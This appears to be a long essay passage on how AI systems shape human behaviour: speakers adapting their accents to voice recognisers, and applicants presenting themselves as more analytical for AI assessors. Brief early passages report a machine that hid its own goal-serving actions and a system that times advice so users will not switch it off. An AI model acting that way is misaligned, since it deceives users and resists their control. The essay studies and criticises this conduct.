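A reasonable way to tell helpful influence from manipulation is to ask whose goal the influence serves, whether the system discloses it, and whether the person can refuse. The ultrasound software that shows a nurse where to move the probe does well on all three questions, because the nurse wants a good image, can see the instruction and can ignore it. The machine in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment served its own goal and hid its actions.

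Vodrahalli and colleagues altered the confidence figures they showed people in a way that served those people's goal of answering correctly, but nobody told them about the change, so they had no chance to refuse it. Telling them might also have stopped it from working, because people who know that a confidence figure is inflated can discount it. By contrast, withholding a recommendation so that someone thinks for themselves could still work after the software has explained why. Designers have good reason not to use an influence that they expect to fail once users understand it.

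People also need a practical way to refuse. In Hong and colleagues' study, cooks who wanted to make onion soup could not get past a partner who was blocking the onions. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) describes a system that predicts when its advice will lead people to switch it off, and times the advice to prevent that. This helps users if the system drops useless interruptions, but harms them if it withholds a warning they need because they might find it annoying.

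When a system has changed what someone wants, it's hard to say whose goal it serves, but designers can still make it disclose its influence and let the person refuse. Alice's assistant could tell her that talking less about her diet would probably make her happier, and ask whether she wants that. It should ask before it starts soothing her worries, because afterwards her answer would partly reflect the soothing.

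## Speech recognition: speakers who change how they talk

Software can also change people's behaviour without being designed to. When a voice assistant mishears a request, the speaker tries saying it another way, and whatever works becomes a habit. The speaker's only feedback is whether the assistant did what they wanted.

### An error with no explanation

When a voice request fails, the speaker knows that something went wrong but not what to change. They may have talked too fast, used a rare word or pronounced a vowel in a way the recogniser seldom met in training, or there may have been background noise. Voice assistants have no equivalent of the Graffiti stroke chart, where a writer who got a U instead of a V could look up the approved stroke.

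Speakers can also learn the wrong lesson from trial and error. Suppose an assistant understands someone's requests 60% of the time, no matter how they speak. If they speak louder after a failure, the next attempt still has a 60% chance of working, so speaking louder will usually seem to have helped even though it made no difference. If they also slow down and avoid slang, they can't tell which change, if any, helped, and may keep all three.

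Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, interviewed 16 multicultural users who had had bad experiences with voice assistants. One man had tried to add Indian spices to his shopping cart through Amazon's Alexa, using both their English and Hindi names. When neither worked, he wondered whether he had the wrong words, then suggested "accent training" for himself. The training would help only if his accent was the problem, which he had no way of knowing.

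Another participant's grandmother used Siri to make phone calls, but the calls kept going to the wrong people. Her family insisted she must be saying the commands wrongly. When they visited, they found she had been saying them correctly.

Learning the wrong lesson from a device's errors matters more when people use the device to practise speaking. *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties* warns that neither patients nor their therapists can tell whether an error came from the speech or the device. Patients might then pick up bad speech habits or blame themselves for the device's mistakes. The recogniser can also change without warning, so a patient's apparent improvement may be due only to better software.

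### Putting on another voice

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked speakers of several US dialects what they do when speech recognition fails. The participants were mainly Black people in Atlanta, Black people and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Hispanic and Black Caribbean people in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. Of 494 people recruited, 215 met the study's criteria and gave nearly complete answers, in an interview or online, between July 2023 and August 2025. They ticked every strategy they used and described their experiences in their own words.

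| Response to failed recognition | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Change way of speaking or switch dialect | 58% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| Speak louder | not asked | 59% | 84% | 88% |
| Slow down | not asked | 69% | 72% | 76% |
| Enunciate more | not asked | 48% | 84% | 84% |
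| Change words or phrases | not asked | 54% | 60% | 72% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" when they wanted Siri to respond immediately. Another spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, which worked but felt awkward. Wenzel and Kaufman heard similar accounts. One woman mispronounced her relatives' names on purpose so her assistant would call them. Others put on a different accent, though one man pointed out that "how good your fake accent is also matters". Another participant spoke clearly and loudly to a navigation app while driving, but the app still didn't recognize what she said.

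Many of Liang and Wassink's participants blamed themselves even though they knew the technology wasn't designed for people like them. One participant in Tucson always wondered what they were doing wrong, while recognising that it wasn't their fault. Another in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

The survey did not include speakers of mainstream American English, who presumably also repeat themselves and raise their voices at times. It therefore can't show how much more work the participants did than mainstream speakers do, although mainstream speakers have little reason to switch dialect. Liang and Wassink interpret the last row of the table as giving up speech recognition completely, but everyone in the study had reported using voice technology regularly. Many may have meant that they gave up on a particular product, or only for the moment.

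### How speech to a device differs, and whether it helps

*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison, in which 68 adults and 49 children read short sentences over a video call to an Alexa device and to a human experimenter. Both listeners followed the same script, which included mishearing four of the 24 words.

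People spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa than to a human listener. Their sentences lasted an estimated 10% longer, but the average rise in pitch was tiny, less than a fifth of a semitone. Alexa and the human listener made the same number of errors, so the difference probably came from what people already expected of voice assistants. The researchers could not measure loudness because the call software evened out the volume, but they cite earlier experiments in which adults spoke louder to devices.

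Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, found that speakers of African American English also slowed down for a voice assistant and varied their pitch less. According to AIP Publishing, the 19 participants asked the same questions as if speaking to an assistant, a familiar person and a stranger.

Neither experiment tested whether the changes improved recognition. Cohn and colleagues scripted Alexa's replies, so it would have "misheard" the same words however clearly people spoke.

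Song, Rojas and Pycha (2025), in *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools*, tested how speaking pace affects recognition by having 21 people ask a real Alexa device to spell words at their everyday pace and at a faster one, in either order. Pace made almost no difference for common words with few similar-sounding alternatives, but for rare words with many, Alexa got 78% right at the everyday pace and 60% at the faster one.

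So it helps not to rush, but the experiment didn't test speaking more slowly than usual, which is what people do with devices. Song and colleagues cite older research in which recognisers made more errors with both very slow and very fast speech. Their own participants all spoke the same northern US dialect, so the results don't show whether a change of pace makes up for an unfamiliar accent.

People's sense of what sounds clear may also be unreliable. According to *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), slowing speech down uniformly made it seem clearer to listeners but increased word errors. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, also responded to changes in pace differently from human listeners.

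Switching to a mainstream accent is more likely to work, because recognisers usually make fewer errors with mainstream speech. But the speaker has to imitate the accent well enough, and the evidence that switching helps comes mostly from people's own accounts.

### Who has to change most

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers in the United States and 19% for white speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts that the gap remained when both groups said identical phrases.

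More recent systems make far fewer errors, but the gap has not closed. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the US reading the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The gap in percentage points is much smaller than in the 2020 study, but the ratio is larger, about 3 to 1 instead of just under 2 to 1. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different recordings.

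Suppose each request is five words long and fails if the recogniser gets any word wrong, and that errors are independent. Then 13% of requests would fail at a word error rate of 2.8%, and 36% at 8.5%. Someone who made 20 requests a day would have about three failures at the lower rate and seven at the higher rate.

Each failure may also take more work to fix for someone whose dialect the recogniser handles badly. They may have to change their vowels, grammar or vocabulary, while a mainstream speaker who was drowned out by a lorry can just repeat the request. In the first section's formula, the dialect speaker's closeness term D is larger, because they have to move further from how they normally talk. Schneider wanted to protect human diversity by limiting that distance, but here only the speaker's patience limits it.

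Tests in which people read prompts aloud probably understate the problem, because everyone uses the same words and grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, used about 10,000 utterances from interviews. They studied two regular features of African American English: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and simplifying the end of a word, as when "test" becomes "tes'". The missing verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while the shortened ending mainly affected recognition of that word. A speaker who responded to an error by enunciating every word would still leave out the verb.

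Larger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature. A larger model can even do worse on accented speech. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, the largest version of Whisper had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 17.6% for the smallest. About half of the large version's errors were words it had added. It transcribed advice to "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", an error that seems to give speakers little to learn from.

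*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it measured the difference in error rate between a mainstream accent and the accent with the most errors. This gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets. Some systems were also far worse with minority accents than systems released earlier. These systems came from different organisations, so the comparison does not show what happened to users of any one product, but a way of talking that works with one system may fail with another. Several of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants had switched from Android phones to iPhones and found Siri worse than their previous assistant.

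Speech recognition therefore makes more errors for some groups than for others, but it is less clear that people who experience more errors change their speech more. In Cohn and Mengesha's small experiment, people who reported frequent recognition errors did not adjust their pace or pitch more than others. People can also adapt by switching dialect, which the experiment did not measure.

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that expecting people with accents to adapt is a language policy, even if nobody has written it down. The designers have in effect decided which ways of speaking the system will serve.

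### Logs of speech that people have already altered

Developers may not notice that the policy exists, because successful adaptation hides the errors that led to it. Suppose a recogniser gets 20% of a group's requests wrong when they speak naturally, but 8% when they put on another accent. If three quarters of the requests come in the put-on accent, the developer's logs will show an error rate of 11%. If the people who still speak naturally then give up on the product, the rate will fall to 8%, and the product will seem to have improved although the software hasn't changed.

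Retraining the model on those logs could entrench the problem, because they would contain a lot of the put-on accent and little of the group's ordinary speech. People who blame themselves are also less likely to complain. Liang and Wassink point out that developers do not see the work people do to make the system function.

Standard tests often miss the problem too. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports on the systems they studied, and only 12 took a variety of accents into account at all.

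*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a program that works out, partly from how people speak, whether they are talking to a device or to another person. People tend to address devices more loudly, slowly and deliberately, so the device might ignore someone who talks to it as they would to a friend.

Developers could look for requests that failed several times before succeeding, and use the successful attempt to label the failed ones. This resembles storing handwriting that was misread as a U after the writer corrects it to a V. But this method would miss people who alter their speech before the first attempt, as Cohn and colleagues' participants did.

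Recordings of ordinary conversation would fill that gap. About three quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to provide voice samples, though some wanted payment. Developers would need to record volunteers talking to other people, because volunteers reading prompts into a phone might switch to the voice they normally use with their phones.

### When adapting is reasonable

People also adjust to human listeners, and speaking more carefully to a listener who is struggling is not in itself harmful. People exaggerate their vowels when talking to infants and foreigners, according to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026). When participants in Cohn and colleagues' study repeated a misheard word, they slowed down about as much for the human experimenter as for Alexa.

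But human listeners usually adapt too. They get used to an unfamiliar accent and can say which word they missed. Song and colleagues found no consistent improvement in Alexa's recognition as it heard more of the same person's voice, so the speaker had to keep adapting. Switching dialect is also a more personal change for many people than slowing down, because dialect is part of their identity.

Some people refuse to keep adapting. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants wrote a break-up letter to Alexa, asking why she should have to "repeatedly bend over backwards" to be understood. Another went back to keeping his appointments in a paper journal after Google Assistant entered meetings wrongly. Refusing causes few problems when a keyboard or a notebook works just as well, but more when someone is driving or when a clinic or public service answers its phone with a speech recogniser.

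Better recognition would reduce the need to adapt, and falling error rates have probably already done so for many people. But they may keep using their device voice after they stop needing it, because while it works they have no reason to try their ordinary one. After an update, a company could invite people to speak normally, if it had first tested the new version on recordings of their normal speech.

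## Applicants and workers who know an AI will judge them

When a voice assistant fails, the speaker finds out that something went wrong, but someone who records a job interview for AI software may hear nothing for weeks and never learn why they failed. Applicants have to guess beforehand what the software scores highly, and they adapt their answers to that guess, so the first mistake may be theirs. For example, a nursing applicant who assumes that an AI values only logic might leave out how she calmed a frightened patient. If the software gives credit for such stories, it will underrate her even though it recognised every word she said.

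### More analytical for an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Compared with people who expected a human to assess them, those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotion.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told a random half that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. They didn't tell either group what the task was. On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82). Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. In a sample that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the difference was 0.3 standard deviations. It was larger among younger people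 but didn't vary significantly with knowledge of AI.

Applicants have nothing at stake when they only imagine applying, so the researchers also had 1,789 people apply for a real research pool. Applicants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The researchers added up the positions of the four analytical traits, so a lower total means applicants described themselves as more analytical, and an even mix gives 18. The median was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an AI, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places. The effect is small but statistically reliable.

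People also adjust how they describe themselves for human assessors. In another study, participants who described themselves with no mention of assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. Those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. If the first figure is close to the truth, people exaggerated more than twice as much for the AI.

Goergen and colleagues used this study to estimate how the choice of assessor might affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people above 6 on the scale, 27% of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but fail if a human did. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Some of that 27% is probably ordinary inconsistency, because people answered twice, at least four days apart, and some would have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor both times. Real employers also consider much more than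 one self-rating.

### Changing the belief

Participants believed that an AI cares more about analytical traits than a human does. In the college study, they rated this emphasis at 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, and people who held the belief more strongly shifted their answers more. That is only a correlation, so the researchers tried to change the belief in two experiments. In a third experiment, they told some people that an AI would handle the early stages but a human would make the final decision. The table gives the median totals for the trait-ranking task.

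| What the extra group did or learned | Human assessor | AI assessor | Extra group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote why their expectations of the AI might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrote why an AI might focus on emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Learned that a human would make the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

Questioning the belief removed the effect, which is good evidence that the belief causes it. But many people quit when they reached the writing task, which weakens this evidence. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the extra group, compared with 27 and 28 from the other two groups, so those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

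In the second experiment, participants were told that it was wrong to think an algorithm couldn't process emotions. They then presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor did. They seem to have taken this as a hint about what to show the AI.

Giving a human the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. An employer who adds a human reviewer at the end will still receive applications written partly for the AI.

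### Writing captions for ChatGPT

Self-descriptions are easy to adjust. Almog, Lippman and Martin's *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) studied whether people also do a job differently for an AI judge. In November 2024, the researchers paid 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photos. They told a random half that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the other half that a graduate student would. Both groups knew the judge wanted interesting, effortful and accurate captions. In fact, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption from 0 to 9.

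| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

In the last two rows, the AI-judge group did better than the other group in the students' grades but worse in ChatGPT's, largely because of caption length. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the students' grades and 0.5 to ChatGPT's. The AI-judge group wrote 22 characters more, which should have given it a lead of about 0.22 points with the students, but it led by only 0.10. At equal length, the students graded its captions about 0.12 points lower, and ChatGPT graded them about 0.38 lower. Across several ways of grading, Almog and colleagues estimate the gap at 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

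However, comparing captions of equal length may not be right, because if an AI judge leads people to write more and readers prefer longer captions, the extra length is part of the judge's effect. Going by the students' grades, a company would have got slightly better captions by announcing an AI judge, partly because the students liked pasted captions and people told to expect an AI judge pasted more. The grades did not differ significantly between the groups when pasted and unpasted captions were compared separately.

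Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that someone used an outside tool, such as a chatbot. Pasting also explains the difference in speed, which disappears when they compare the groups' pasted and typed captions separately. But 26 participants, who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, produced roughly three quarters of all the pasted captions. One group pasted about 200 more captions than the other, as many as ten people would produce by pasting every time. So the near doubling in pasted captions could largely reflect how many habitual pasters ended up in each group.

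People may use AI tools more when an AI will judge them, but they may also use them less when a human judge can see. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied on AI recommendations 14% less when a human resources specialist could see them doing so, and did worse at the task as a result.

### Why the bonus was relative

The caption writers earned $1 whenever a caption ranked in the top 30% for its photo. If the bonus had instead required a grade of 7, people could have made less effort because they expected ChatGPT to give almost everyone an 8. Under a ranking, adding a point to every grade changes nobody's position, so expecting leniency gives people no reason to make less effort.

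Other beliefs about the judge could still affect what people write. Someone who thinks ChatGPT can't tell a vivid caption from a dull one has less reason to polish, because it would hardly improve their rank. Someone who thinks it rewards length will write more. Pride may matter too. When Almog and colleagues asked how happy a high score from the judge made people feel, regardless of the money, the average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT.

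Employers have a reason to accept some loss of quality because AI grading is much cheaper. Grading all the captions cost $6,480 with the graduate students, compared with $11.67 and a day of programming with ChatGPT.

### Smiling for the software

Applicants in real AI interviews describe similar guesswork. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, interviewed 17 people, mostly students, who had recorded answers for AI interview software, and analysed Reddit posts. Nine of the 17 said they used keywords they expected the software to look for. Five described exaggerating their energy or expressions, such as by forcing a smile. One prepared "like a hackathon", with a calm face, a steady voice and keywords ready. Another wondered whether to smile, hold eye contact or dress formally, because the employer hadn't explained what counted.

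Such testimony is good evidence of what people believe and try. It can't show how common the tactics are, since some of the Reddit forums exist to share interview tips and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. It also can't show whether the tactics worked. One autistic Reddit user reported getting callbacks only after using AI to polish their answers, but they may also have applied for different jobs. The interviewees didn't know what the software scored, so neither they nor the researchers could tell which guesses were wrong.

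People also rehearse and smile for human interviewers, so Goergen and colleagues' experiments are useful because they include a comparison that shows what the AI adds. They also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games. Applicants who suspected that an algorithm was more involved reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

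### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a useful measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. For example, keywords might distinguish good applicants from bad ones until applicants find out that keywords count.

Computer scientists study a version of this problem as strategic classification, in which people alter their features, such as the words in an answer, to pass a classifier. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, surveys the field. In the standard model, the organisation announces its rule first, and each person then picks the features that give the largest net benefit:

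net benefit = value of the result − cost of changing one's features

If passing is worth 5 points to an applicant and each added keyword takes away just under 1, they will add up to five keywords to pass, but none if they need six.

Performative prediction is a broader idea that covers any model whose use changes the data it later receives. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when an organisation retrains its model on the changed data.

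Suppose half of a company's applicants are qualified and naturally use eight keywords, while the other half are unqualified and use four. Each applicant adds only as many keywords as they need to pass, and none if they would need more than five. The company sets the pass mark halfway between the two groups' average keyword counts, rounded up, and resets it each year after learning who was qualified.

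| Year | Pass mark | Unqualified applicants use | Qualified applicants use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | none | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Retraining then no longer changes the model, because both groups average eight and the halfway point is eight. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it is the best model for the data it produces. This model meets that definition, but it is useless because everybody passes.

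A company that anticipated how applicants would respond would set the pass mark at 10. Unqualified applicants could reach only nine, so they wouldn't try, while qualified ones would add two keywords and pass. This rule is the performative optimum, meaning it has the lowest error once people have reacted to it. But a qualified applicant who answers naturally now fails. Podimata describes work by Milli and colleagues showing that when organisations defend against gaming, the burden can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

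Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss (the measure of the model's error), and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Under some further conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimum. A loss that counts pass-or-fail mistakes lacks the required curvature, so the guarantee doesn't cover the keyword example.

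Retraining may also never settle. If a traffic app predicts a jam and every driver avoids the road, the road will be clear. An app that learns from this will predict a clear road next time, and the drivers will come back and cause a jam. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continually learning algorithms will converge to stability, but the keyword example shows why an employer should want more than stability.

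Most of this work is theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data but with simulated applicants, and Podimata says the field still needs a concrete application to test its methods on. But retraining on adapted behaviour is also a practical concern, as when a speech system is retrained on logs full of accents that people put on for the device.

### Gaming and real improvement

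Some adaptation is welcome. Podimata contrasts a student who switches to an easier school to improve their class rank with one who studies harder. Both look better to an admissions model, but only the second becomes a better student. In the field's terms, studying changes a causal feature (one that affects the outcome the organisation cares about), while switching schools changes only a proxy.

Someone who ranks "analytical" traits higher when an AI will judge them has not become more analytical, so that is gaming, or at least selective presentation. The longer captions are harder to classify, because the extra length could be useful detail or padding. Prompt Coach's test left a similar doubt, because the model that taught the developers also marked their prompts.

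An employer can find out which features cause good job performance by seeing what happens when people adapt. If applicants start using more keywords and the people it hires do no better at the job, keywords were only a proxy. If applicants start practising a skill and then perform better at the job, the skill probably matters. Podimata describes a proof by Bechavod and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, repeated retraining can recover the true causes this way. The employer needs to measure job performance, not just interview scores.

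### Telling people what the AI values

Applicants who know that an AI will assess them also need to know what it looks for, or they may guess wrong. One applicant whom Sakib and colleagues interviewed wanted only "a simple breakdown of what's being evaluated". According to Goergen and colleagues, laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require organisations to be open about AI assessment, but in their experiments, announcing that an AI would do the assessing was enough to set off the effect.

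That information corrects false beliefs and also tells people what to imitate. If the nurse knew that compassion counted, she would include the frightened patient, but applicants with no such patient would invent one. People readily follow hints, as the group who thought about an AI's capacity for emotion showed.

People can also misjudge how a model scores them even when it has been explained to them. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important, especially when a model had many features or very unequal weights. An applicant might therefore spend an evening on something worth 5% of the score. The organisation can also lose if qualified people put in too little effort to pass while unqualified people put in more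 than enough.

Keeping the criteria secret can also be unfair, because applicants swap theories on Reddit and those with well-informed friends will make better guesses. Podimata describes research by Bechavod and colleagues in which people learn about a rule from their peers, and some groups can end up worse off because they know less. Publishing the criteria would at least give everyone the same information to start with.

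Whether telling people what an AI measures helps probably depends on how easily they can fake it. An employer can safely announce that a programming test includes empty lists, because applicants can exploit that information only by writing code that handles them. But announcing that the software counts the word "teamwork" would make the count worthless, because applicants could simply add the word. An employer that can't reveal a criterion without ruining it has good reason to look for a better one.

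Employers could also tell applicants what the software ignores. If it doesn't score smiles, eye contact or accent, saying so lets applicants stop performing without giving them anything to imitate. To test this, an employer could randomly assign applicants to receive a list of what counts, a list of what doesn't, or the usual instructions, then compare how well each group's interview scores predict job performance.
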